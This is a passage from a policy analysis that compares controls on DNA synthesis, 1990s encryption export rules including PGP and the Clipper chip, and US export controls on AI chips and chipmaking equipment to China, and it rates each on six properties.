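Screening costs money and sometimes loses a sale. The price of DNA keeps falling, but a flagged order still takes up a highly paid employee's time, as Gronvall told the radio station KBIA. Screening therefore makes up a growing share of each order's cost, and a company that skips it can charge less. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose own company makes synthetic DNA, calls the present arrangement largely an honour system and asks Congress for enforceable rules. Large suppliers also have a commercial interest in such rules, which would remove the price advantage of rivals that skip screening and might be harder for small companies to afford.

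The consortium estimated in 2017 that its members had about 80 percent of the world market. That figure is old and comes from the industry itself. It is also a poor measure of how hard it is to find a supplier that does not screen, because a determined buyer can choose among the companies that make up the other 20 percent. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets targets for the share of suppliers instead. The goal is for more than 80 percent of them to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

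Governments can reduce the price disadvantage by buying only from companies that screen. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 percent of world purchases. They argue that rules for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would also have to comply to sell there. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI already belong to the consortium, although China has no national screening policy. But the new American policy covers only part of the American market. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers with only private customers, whether American or foreign, still have little financial reason to screen.

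Cheaper software would also help. The designers of SecureDNA, a free and automated screening system, say it can check an order without revealing the customer's design to the screener or the list of hazards to the supplier. Customers often regard their designs as trade secrets, and a detailed list of hazards could be dangerous. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) also describes certificates that would let authorised laboratories obtain controlled sequences. The designers hope that free screening will make governments less afraid of putting their companies at a disadvantage. They also expect advances in protein design to gradually weaken the system.

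### Benchtop synthesisers

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. This saves researchers the wait for a delivery, but it removes the company that would have checked the order. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine, but anyone with access to it may then make DNA for years. Supercomputer makers had a similar problem when customers no longer needed them to install and service every machine.

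As early as 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed licensing synthesis machines and the chemicals they use. The industry's main approach now is to build screening into the machine, which sends each sequence to a screening service and starts only after the service approves it. This restores a check on every job, provided that the owner cannot disable it.

The November 2026 policy makes such a lock a condition of federal purchases. A new machine may run only jobs that a NIST-verified screener has authorised, and it may work offline only under limited conditions that NIST has verified. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines, and Gronvall warned that the many machines already in laboratories could still be misused.

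Sentinel Bio's staff wrote in November 2026 that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers. They also said that, because of recent advances in assembling DNA, screening gene-length orders was no longer enough on its own. Both developments make it more important to secure machines that produce short pieces of DNA. The staff acknowledge that synthesis screening could eventually become less useful than they had hoped.

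### Rating on the six properties

| Property | DNA from commercial suppliers | DNA from benchtop machines |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Medium: there are other ways to obtain a pathogen | Low: suppliers sell the same DNA |
| Detectable | High at companies that screen, low elsewhere | High with built-in screening, low without |
| Excludable | Medium: one careless supplier is enough | Medium for new machines with a lock, low for older ones |
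| Measurable | Medium: software can score similarity to a known threat better than danger | Medium with built-in screening, low without |
| Concentrated | Medium: consortium members have most of the market, but many others sell DNA | Low once laboratories own the machines |
| Separable | High: few customers need the most dangerous sequences | High with built-in screening, low without |

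## Encryption software: controlling something that can be copied

An encryption program needs no scarce material and runs on an ordinary computer, and anyone with a copy can make more at almost no cost. The author of a free program may never learn who has it, whereas a DNA company at least sees each order. Despite this, the United States tried until 2000 to slow the spread of strong encryption abroad, mainly by limiting the length of the keys in exported products. A key is a string of binary digits (bits), and a longer one is harder to guess.

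### Why encryption counted as a munition

The United States put encryption on its Munitions List with weapons because armed forces used it to hide their plans. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, quotes a State Department official who said that wider use of encryption would make it easier for foreign targets to deny the United States vital information. His statement also mentions terrorists and drug smugglers.

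According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials wanted the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption, though senior intelligence officials accepted that interception would become harder in the long run whatever they did. Officials also wanted to use the controls to watch the industry, since a company that needed a licence had to tell the government in detail what its product could do.

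Before 1983 every export of cryptography needed its own State Department licence. In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association that companies could export mass-market programs more freely if the programs used one of two approved ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. These programs could use public keys of up to 512 bits to exchange the short keys. To check a product, the State Department sent the company test data and a key, then compared the product's encrypted output with the correct result. Products made only for banking could use encryption of any strength, and Americans could use any encryption within the United States.

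### How long a short key lasts

A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. An eavesdropper can try them one after another, a method called brute force, and will on average find the right one halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the work. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data, has 56-bit keys, so a full search takes 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 times as many attempts as for a 40-bit key.

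In the 1990s researchers and volunteers competed to break messages that others had encrypted as public challenges. The table relies mostly on Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*.

| Key | Challenge | Machines | Time taken | Share of keys tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit | July 1995 | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | Just over half |
| 40-bit | August 1995 | Computers of about 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 47% |
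| 40-bit | January 1997 | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours | About a third |
| 48-bit | January 1997 | Up to 5,000 computers at once | 13 days | 58% |
| 56-bit DES | January 1997 | Up to 14,000 computers in a day | About 90 days | 52% |
| 56-bit DES | January 1998 | Tens of thousands of computers | 39 days | 88% |
| 56-bit DES | July 1998 | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 25% |
| 56-bit DES | January 1999 | The same machine and volunteers' computers | 22 hours | 22% |

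Luck affected the times, as the last column shows, but the 40-bit result of January 1997 needed little of it. Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, reported testing 100 billion keys an hour on idle machines at the University of California, Berkeley, where he was a graduate student. At that speed he could have tried every 40-bit key in 11 hours. Trei (1997) noted that the export version of Netscape, the leading web browser of the time, used keys of this length.

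Officials maintained that 56-bit keys were much harder to break. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, quotes one official who told a Senate subcommittee in March 1998 that decrypting a single message had taken 14,000 Pentium-level computers more than four months, and that the FBI had no such resources. To disprove such claims, EFF built the machine that won the July 1998 challenge. In it, an ordinary personal computer directed custom chips with more than 37,000 search units, according to Rambus' *des key search*. The project cost less than $250,000.

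The machine tested 88 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every DES key in a little over nine days. At the same speed, trying every 40-bit key would have taken about 12 seconds, and trying every 128-bit key about 10<sup>20</sup> years. EFF published the chip designs only as a printed book, because posting them on the internet might have been a crime.

### PGP and the printed book

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon reached users abroad. Programmers outside the United States helped write the second version, which appeared in 1992 with a 128-bit cipher designed in Switzerland. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years over the export of PGP, which was classed as a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996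 without charging him. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it could not have removed the copies already in circulation.

The export rules treated printed programs differently from programs on a disk. In 1994 officials ruled that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could go abroad freely, but that a disk of the same programs needed a licence. The next year MIT Press published PGP's source code (the form of a program that people write and read) as a book, and in 1997 Zimmermann's company did the same with a new version. Volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages, corrected the errors and built a working program from the text, so strong encryption left the country without anyone exporting software. The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, but doing so would have meant requiring export licences for books.

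### Foreign products and online commerce

A buyer who could not get strong encryption from an American company could often get it elsewhere. EFF cites a December 1997 count of 281 foreign products and 466 American ones with DES. Other exporting countries had controls too, but after CoCom ended, none could veto another's sales.

The web gave ordinary people a reason to use encryption. Shops needed it to protect card numbers, and banks needed it for their customers and for transfers between themselves. American software companies had to sell foreign customers a weaker product or maintain two versions. Vermeer finds some evidence that they lost market share to foreign competitors, and says the rules also slowed the adoption of encryption inside the United States. The National Research Council cautioned that ending the controls would not guarantee American companies a foreign market, partly because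 customers take time to build new products into existing systems.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the government offered companies strong encryption that they could export freely, provided the government could still read the messages. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed a cipher with 80-bit keys and put it in a tamper-resistant device called the Clipper chip. The government would hold a copy of each chip's secret key, an arrangement known as key escrow. The plan tried to move the control point from software back into hardware, as some proposals for AI chips would also do.

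*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains how the Clipper chip worked. Two telephones first agreed on a temporary key for their call. Each chip then sent a 128-bit packet, encrypted with a key that all Clipper chips shared. The packet contained the chip's serial number, the temporary key encrypted with the chip's own secret key, and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors or tampering.

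Police with a wiretap order would record the call, decrypt the packet with the shared key and send the chip's serial number to two escrow agencies. Each agency held one part of the chip's secret key, and the police needed both parts to recover the temporary key and then the conversation. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a packet with a valid checksum, which was supposed to stop users from leaving the packet out.

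Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed in 1994 that the checksum was too short. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 values, so a user could try false packets until one passed. The chips would encrypt the call normally, but the packet would contain nothing the police could use. NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, replied that the technology still met its basic aim of giving users good security while allowing lawful wiretaps, and that nobody had to use it. The criminals the police most wanted to hear had the strongest reason to use false packets, though most users would probably not have bothered.

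Few people bought the chip. AT&T was the only company to make a complete product with it, a telephone attachment that cost more than $1,000. AT&T had planned to use DES but switched to Clipper after the government agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new model. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw. Software could encrypt messages at almost no extra cost, whereas Clipper needed a special chip. Customers also had to trust a secret cipher and a government database of keys that would attract thieves. Officials tried several revised schemes under the name "key recovery" but had given up by the end of the decade.

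### Bernstein and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle while a doctoral student at Berkeley. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that cannot feasibly be reversed. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd and wrote Snuffle to show how to make a cipher out of any good hash function. His source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code or his academic paper about it. He sued, and the department then dropped its claim over the paper.

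A district court ruled for Bernstein in 1996, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing rules violated the constitutional protection of free speech because they required scientists to get permission before publishing, let officials refuse on vague grounds, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no appeal to a court.

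The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority answered that speech is still protected when it has a practical use. Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought exporting code was more like conduct than speech, because most people who want encryption code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in discussing the code.

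The majority described its ruling as narrow and left open whether object code, the form a computer runs, has the same protection. The ruling did not become a lasting precedent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew it to rehear the case, then sent the case back to the district court in April 2000 because the government had changed the rules. That same month, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code, but did not strike down the controls.

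### The liberalisation of 2000

At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published on 14 January, Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other private users, and to sell retail products to governments as well. Publicly available source code no longer needed a licence. In October the bureau stopped distinguishing between government and private customers for the European Union and eight other countries, and removed a 30-day waiting period.

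The American government still forbade commercial sales to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, according to USIA (2000), a government information service. Companies still had to submit most strong products for a technical review before exporting them, and needed licences to sell specialised ones to many foreign governments. The government had given up its limit on key length for ordinary customers, but it could still see much of what the industry was selling.

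### What the controls achieved

The controls worked mainly on ordinary products. Most people use whatever security comes with their software, so the 40-bit limit affected far more users than the few who would look for PGP. It kept a great deal of foreign traffic easy to read for most of the 1990s. Delay was one of the government's stated aims, and the policy partly achieved it. How much useful intelligence the policy produced is secret.

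Later police wiretap records suggest that the worst fears about ending the controls were exaggerated. Blaze reports that American investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could often get messages or keys from a computer at one end of the communication instead. But these figures don't cover foreign intelligence, which was the main reason for the export controls, and they predate widespread default encryption on phones and messaging services.

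The controls also did damage that outlasted them. Web software had to communicate with the weaker export versions, so its designers included "export-grade" modes, and many websites and browsers still supported them long after 2000. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone who controlled part of a network could trick modern programs into using 512-bit export-grade keys. In 1999, breaking a 512-bit key had taken 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer more than seven months, but by 2015 an attacker could do it in hours with about $100 of rented computing power. Software makers then removed the old modes. Vermeer links export-grade cryptography to another weakness, found in 2023 in a radio standard that emergency services use.

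### Why the controls failed

Nobody could withdraw PGP once it was public because anyone could copy it, and the same would be true of an AI model's weights. But copying does not explain why the limits on commercial products ended. Netscape could easily have put strong encryption in its export version, but it did not because it was an American company that the government could prosecute. Controls on such companies mostly held until the government chose to relax them.

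Foreign supply and commercial value explain that choice better. Because foreign products were available, refusing a licence might cost an American company a sale without denying the customer encryption. Online commerce then gave banks, shops and their customers an interest in strong products, so each year of delay cost more. Legal protection probably hastened the end of the controls. The government was already loosening the rules when the Ninth Circuit ruled, but the prospect of losing in court made it risky to keep controlling published code.

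The Clipper chip helps separate these causes. Nobody could copy the chip freely, one licensed company made it, and no court blocked it. It still failed, because buyers could get cheaper encryption that the government could not read. Controlling a piece of hardware is little use if people can do the same job without it.

### Rating on the six properties

| Property | American commercial products, 1990s | Published code such as PGP | Clipper chip |
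|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Low: foreign products and free software could replace them | Low: there were many equivalents | Low: ordinary software did the same job |
| Detectable | High: companies applied for licences | Low: anyone could copy it privately | High in normal use, lower with false packets |
| Excludable | Medium: large companies obeyed, but foreign ones could sell | Low: nobody could recall the copies | High |
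| Measurable | High: officials could check key length | Low: key length was clear, but nobody could count users | High: each chip had a serial number |
| Concentrated | Medium: a few American companies led the market | Low | High: one manufacturer |
| Separable | Medium at first, low once online commerce grew | Low: the same code protected everyone | Medium: users kept encryption but had to trust the escrow system |

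## AI chips and the machines that make them

Anyone can copy an encryption program, but copying an AI chip requires a factory that costs $20 billion or more and uses machines that only a few suppliers sell. Since October 2022 the United States has used the difficulty of making AI chips to slow China's AI industry. China has responded by smuggling in foreign chips and by making its own.

### The supply chain

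Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the world's AI chips but manufactures none of them. It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. In the printing step, called lithography, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer or add new material. A finished chip has dozens of layers and tens of billions of tiny electronic switches called transistors.

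With ordinary memory, a processor this fast would spend much of its time waiting for data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and have thousands of short connections to it. Mounting the processor and the memory together is called advanced packaging, and TSMC does most of that as well.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share of the largest |
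|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Immersion DUV lithography machines | ASML, Nikon | 98.7% (2026) |
| Making the most advanced chips for other companies | TSMC, Samsung | About 90% (2020) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Somewhat over half (2025) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and a few others | Most |
| Design of data-centre graphics processors | Nvidia, AMD | Over 90% (2023) |

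The immersion figure is from ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), and the manufacturing and design shares are from Sastry and colleagues. The design figure leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon develop for their own data centres, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips is lower. Google and Amazon still depend on outside manufacturers, mainly TSMC, and on the same three memory makers.

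The United States makes few of these chips itself, but its law covers most of the supply chain. It claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology or equipment, and practically every advanced factory uses American equipment. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the other leading equipment makers, tightened their own export rules in 2023. American control would be much weaker if either country refused to cooperate.

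### Why EUV lithography is hard to reproduce

The finest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

$$\text{line width} = k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and *k*₁ depends on the manufacturing process and cannot fall below 0.25.

The best machines that China can buy use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. As Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, the immersion version puts a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to print smaller patterns. The water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With the process factor *k*₁ at 0.28, the finest line is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or 40 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres,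 so the same formula gives about 11 nanometres, even with a smaller aperture of 0.33.

A factory can get finer patterns out of an immersion machine by printing one layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses this method. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, which reduces the number of working chips on each wafer. The method can produce chips of the "7-nanometre" generation, a name that no longer describes the size of anything on the chip.

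EUV light is hard to work with because almost every material absorbs it, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects at most about 70 percent of the light, so after ten mirrors less than 3 percent is left (0.7<sup>10</sup> = 0.028). The source must therefore be very bright. A laser hits microscopic droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second and turns them into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light.

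Commercial machines now produce more than 600 watts of EUV light, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. ASML spent more than 20 years developing the light source with Cymer, an American company it bought in 2013, and Trumpf, a German laser maker. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* reports that the complete machine has hundreds of thousands of parts from more than 800 suppliers. To copy the machine, a country also has to reproduce the work of many of those suppliers.

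EUV machines are also easy to keep track of. Each one is about the size of a bus, ASML sells only a few dozen a year, and its engineers install and maintain them. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China.

### The TPP formula

The American rules of October 2022 required a licence to send China a chip that met two conditions. Its speed multiplied by the bit length of its numbers had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both. Nvidia then sold China the A800, the same processor with a slower connection, and later made the H800 from its newer H100 in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

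In October 2023 officials dropped the connection test and set thresholds for total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bit length}$$

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The formula excludes the extra speed that some chips reach when many of the numbers are zero. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score.

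Exporters needed a licence for any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. They also needed one for a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more if its performance density, which is its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. Without this second test, a company could have avoided the limit by splitting a powerful processor into several smaller ones. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of about 19. A lower tier of the rule covered some weaker chips.

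Like MTOPS, the measure that officials once used for supercomputers, TPP is flawed because it scores arithmetic and ignores memory. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the lower tier began for a chip of its density. But the H20 could read its memory faster than an H100. Training speed depends mostly on arithmetic, while the speed of generating text often depends on how fast the chip can read its memory, so the H20 was much more useful for running models than its TPP suggested.

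### Changes to the rules and sales to China

| Date | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for fast chips with fast connections, and for chipmaking equipment | Blocked the A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | TPP and density thresholds | Blocked the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Made it harder for Chinese companies to build AI chips |
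| January 2025 | Framework of chip limits for most of the world | Withdrawn in May 2025, before most of it took effect |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Stopped H20 sales |
| July–August 2025 | Government agreed to license the H20 for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Made Nvidia's H200 eligible, but not its newer Blackwell chips |
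| November 2026 | Licences for companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil | Aimed at diversion to China |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. It passes both of the January 2026 tests. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000 and fails both. By adding a limit on memory, officials corrected the weakness that the H20 had exposed.

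The looser rules have not restored the trade. In November 2026, Singh reported in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Nvidia had lost access to China's domestic market. This is partly because Beijing has pressed Chinese companies to buy local chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until that month, had repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. One argument for such sales is that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Large Chinese companies still rely heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, to train mainstream models.

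The November 2026 rules also cover Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad, which they can do without importing a chip.

### Smuggling

An AI chip is small and gives off no radiation, so a smuggler can hide it among ordinary electronics. Typically, a company in a third country orders servers that it is allowed to buy and then sends them on to China. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. They said the company and its owner had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months, which is a little over 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each.

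The whole trade is much larger, but nobody can count it directly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on news reports and other evidence of individual deals, which cover an unknown share of the trade. The Financial Times later used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the April 2025 ban on the H20. That figure is a minimum because it includes only sales the reporters could find.

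If all 140,000 chips in the median estimate were H100s, they could do nearly as much arithmetic as a million H20s, about the number that analysts expected Nvidia to sell legally to China in 2024. On the lowest estimate, the smuggled chips would have added only about 7 percent to that legal supply.

Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said his research had found that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China. If he is right, the chips could have been in China illegally, or the companies could have rented them abroad.

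### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought $2 billion of Nvidia products and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped China evade the export rules. Nvidia said it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the products. A year later the Commerce Department had still not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and Singh reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faced criticism for this.

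The New York Times then reported that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman, a former Megaspeed executive. According to HeadTopics' *Jensen Huang built the company that powers AI*, the newspaper said American officials had concluded that she was a spy, recruited to influence Nvidia to make its most advanced chips more available in China. President Trump said the FBI was investigating. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* notes that Beijing rejected the spying allegations.

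Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement, according to Root.cz's *Jensen Huang po skandálu s čínskou podnikatelkou odchází z čela společnosti Nvidia*. Its board had opened an investigation four days earlier, saying it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised Nvidia's secrets or national security (Beebom's *NVIDIA President Jensen Huang Resigns, Board Names Interim CEO* (2026)). Huang said he supported the investigation and would cooperate fully (ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*). Megaspeed also promised to cooperate with the American inquiry.

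None of this proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China, but the case shows a weakness of relying on one dominant supplier. Officials have few inspectors abroad, so they depend on Nvidia to know its customers and report suspicious orders, but Nvidia earns money from every sale.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, designs the country's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC makes them. An American export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. Nvidia sells several million AI chips a year.

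Even these figures may overstate what China can do on its own. TSMC apparently didn't know that it was making processors for Huawei through another customer, and it made perhaps two million or more before it stopped supplying that customer in 2024. Huawei could continue putting these into its products for some time. It also needed high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies had bought abroad and stockpiled before the December 2024 rule and were only beginning to make themselves.

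Huawei's roadmap lists the first version of its Ascend 950 at 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That is a TPP of 8,000, about half that of Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, which uses more electricity and more of SMIC's limited output. According to Singh, DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950 chips, with a target of 2027. A competitive model would be good evidence that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's for large training runs.

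SMIC has also improved without EUV. It made Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro phone processor, the most advanced chip made in China when it appeared in late 2025. Kwang and Lee cite an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the chip performed about as well as the one in a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

### China's lithography machines

Chinese chipmakers still buy many of their lithography machines from ASML, which made about 16 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2026. In July, a state-backed Shanghai company began producing immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports plans to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five planned for 2026 with ASML's 130 a year.

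*China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the first five machines have reached customers, who are testing them in their factories. A machine can pass such tests and still be too slow or unreliable for mass production. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald that China had announced a DUV machine of the same wavelength a few years earlier, and that he had not yet heard of anyone using it for mass production.

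China is further from making its own EUV machines. A team that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. It produces EUV light, but by October 2026 it had not made a working chip. That month a startup called Langdao Silex showed a separate light source. The company says it produces more than 15 watts and has about 90 percent Chinese components.

Langdao reports 15 watts from its prototype EUV light source, far below the 600 that ASML reaches, and the real gap is probably wider. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that Langdao seems to measure the power at the plasma, while ASML measures it after a mirror has collected and focused the light. Nobody outside Langdao has verified its figures. Cymer's early sources delivered up to 11 watts in 2012, and ASML was using 250-watt sources in mass production by 2018. A Chinese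 company might move faster because it knows the method works, but ASML already had complete machines in which to test each improvement.

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different milestones.

| Milestone | Forecast | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale | Mid-2030s | AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, June 2026 |
| Commercial EUV light source | 2029 to 2031 | Langdao Silex |
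| Chips from the Shenzhen EUV prototype | 2028 | Beijing's target |
| Chips from the Shenzhen EUV prototype | 2030 | People familiar with the project |
| Viable EUV machine | Probably not within ten years | Experts who spoke to The Korea Herald |
| Chinese suppliers' share of the home market for chipmaking equipment | 28% in 2026, 52% in 2028 | Bernstein Research |

The July news does not yet show that the forecast the AI Futures Project had made a month earlier was wrong, though ChinaTechNews.com presented it as an embarrassment for the project. Five machines a year is not commercial scale, and even 20 would be about 15 percent of ASML's output. The forecast will look too pessimistic if the 2027 machines arrive on time and print chips reliably. A prototype that makes its first chip in 2028 or 2030 would also be some years from supplying a factory. China therefore seems unlikely to have a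 working EUV industry before the early 2030s. This is uncertain, because the shorter forecasts come from interested parties and the longer ones from people without access to the secret work.

### What the controls have achieved so far

The controls have probably slowed China's most advanced chipmaking. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Kwang and Lee that they did so in the short term, especially in AI. Huawei's low output supports his view, as does the continuing demand for smuggled chips, since companies would not take the legal risk if they could easily buy equivalent chips in China.

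But the controls have also given China a strong reason to replace foreign suppliers. Shah notes that Beijing can keep funding its chipmakers without worrying about returns, much as Stalin did with uranium mining. Limits on chips help this effort by creating a protected market for Huawei, while limits on equipment hinder it by restricting how many chips Huawei can make for that market.

The effect on AI models is less clear. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, greatly narrowed the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the leading American ones. This does not prove that the controls failed, because Moonshot may have used smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have built stronger models or offered them to more customers, but no one has a reliable estimate of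 how much difference the controls made.

### Controls inside the chip

A government loses sight of a chip once a dealer has resold it. Several proposals would make the chip itself report where it is or limit what it can do. The simplest is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

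$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. Delaying the signal can only make a chip look more distant, so a smuggler could not use delays to make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore.

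The location check cannot find a chip that its owner has disconnected, and someone who extracted the chip's key could respond from anywhere. The check also works badly near a border, and a slow network can cause an honest customer to fail it. It would mainly help officials decide which shipments to investigate, because a thousand chips that never respond would be suspicious.

Verifying a chip's location is the most developed of the proposals. Nvidia's recent chips already contain secret keys, and in December 2025 the company said it had built software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. Customers could choose whether to install it. A compulsory version would have to withstand owners' attempts to defeat it.

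Sastry and colleagues discuss other ideas that need more work, including chips that can connect to only a limited number of others, which would prevent large training runs, and chips that need permission from several parties before starting a large run. A state that has the chips in its own laboratories could spend years trying to remove such limits, and nobody has shown that the hardware would withstand the attempt. Hackers could also target any mechanism that locks chips remotely.

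As introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before export. Sellers would have to report any sign that a chip had been moved or tampered with, and officials would study further security mechanisms.

Buyers may object to any such feature. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to ask about possible back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any and argued against building remote switches into chips, citing the failure of the Clipper chip. A customer with no good alternative may accept a location check, but the check would give Huawei a selling point wherever its chips were nearly as good.

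### Are chips like uranium?

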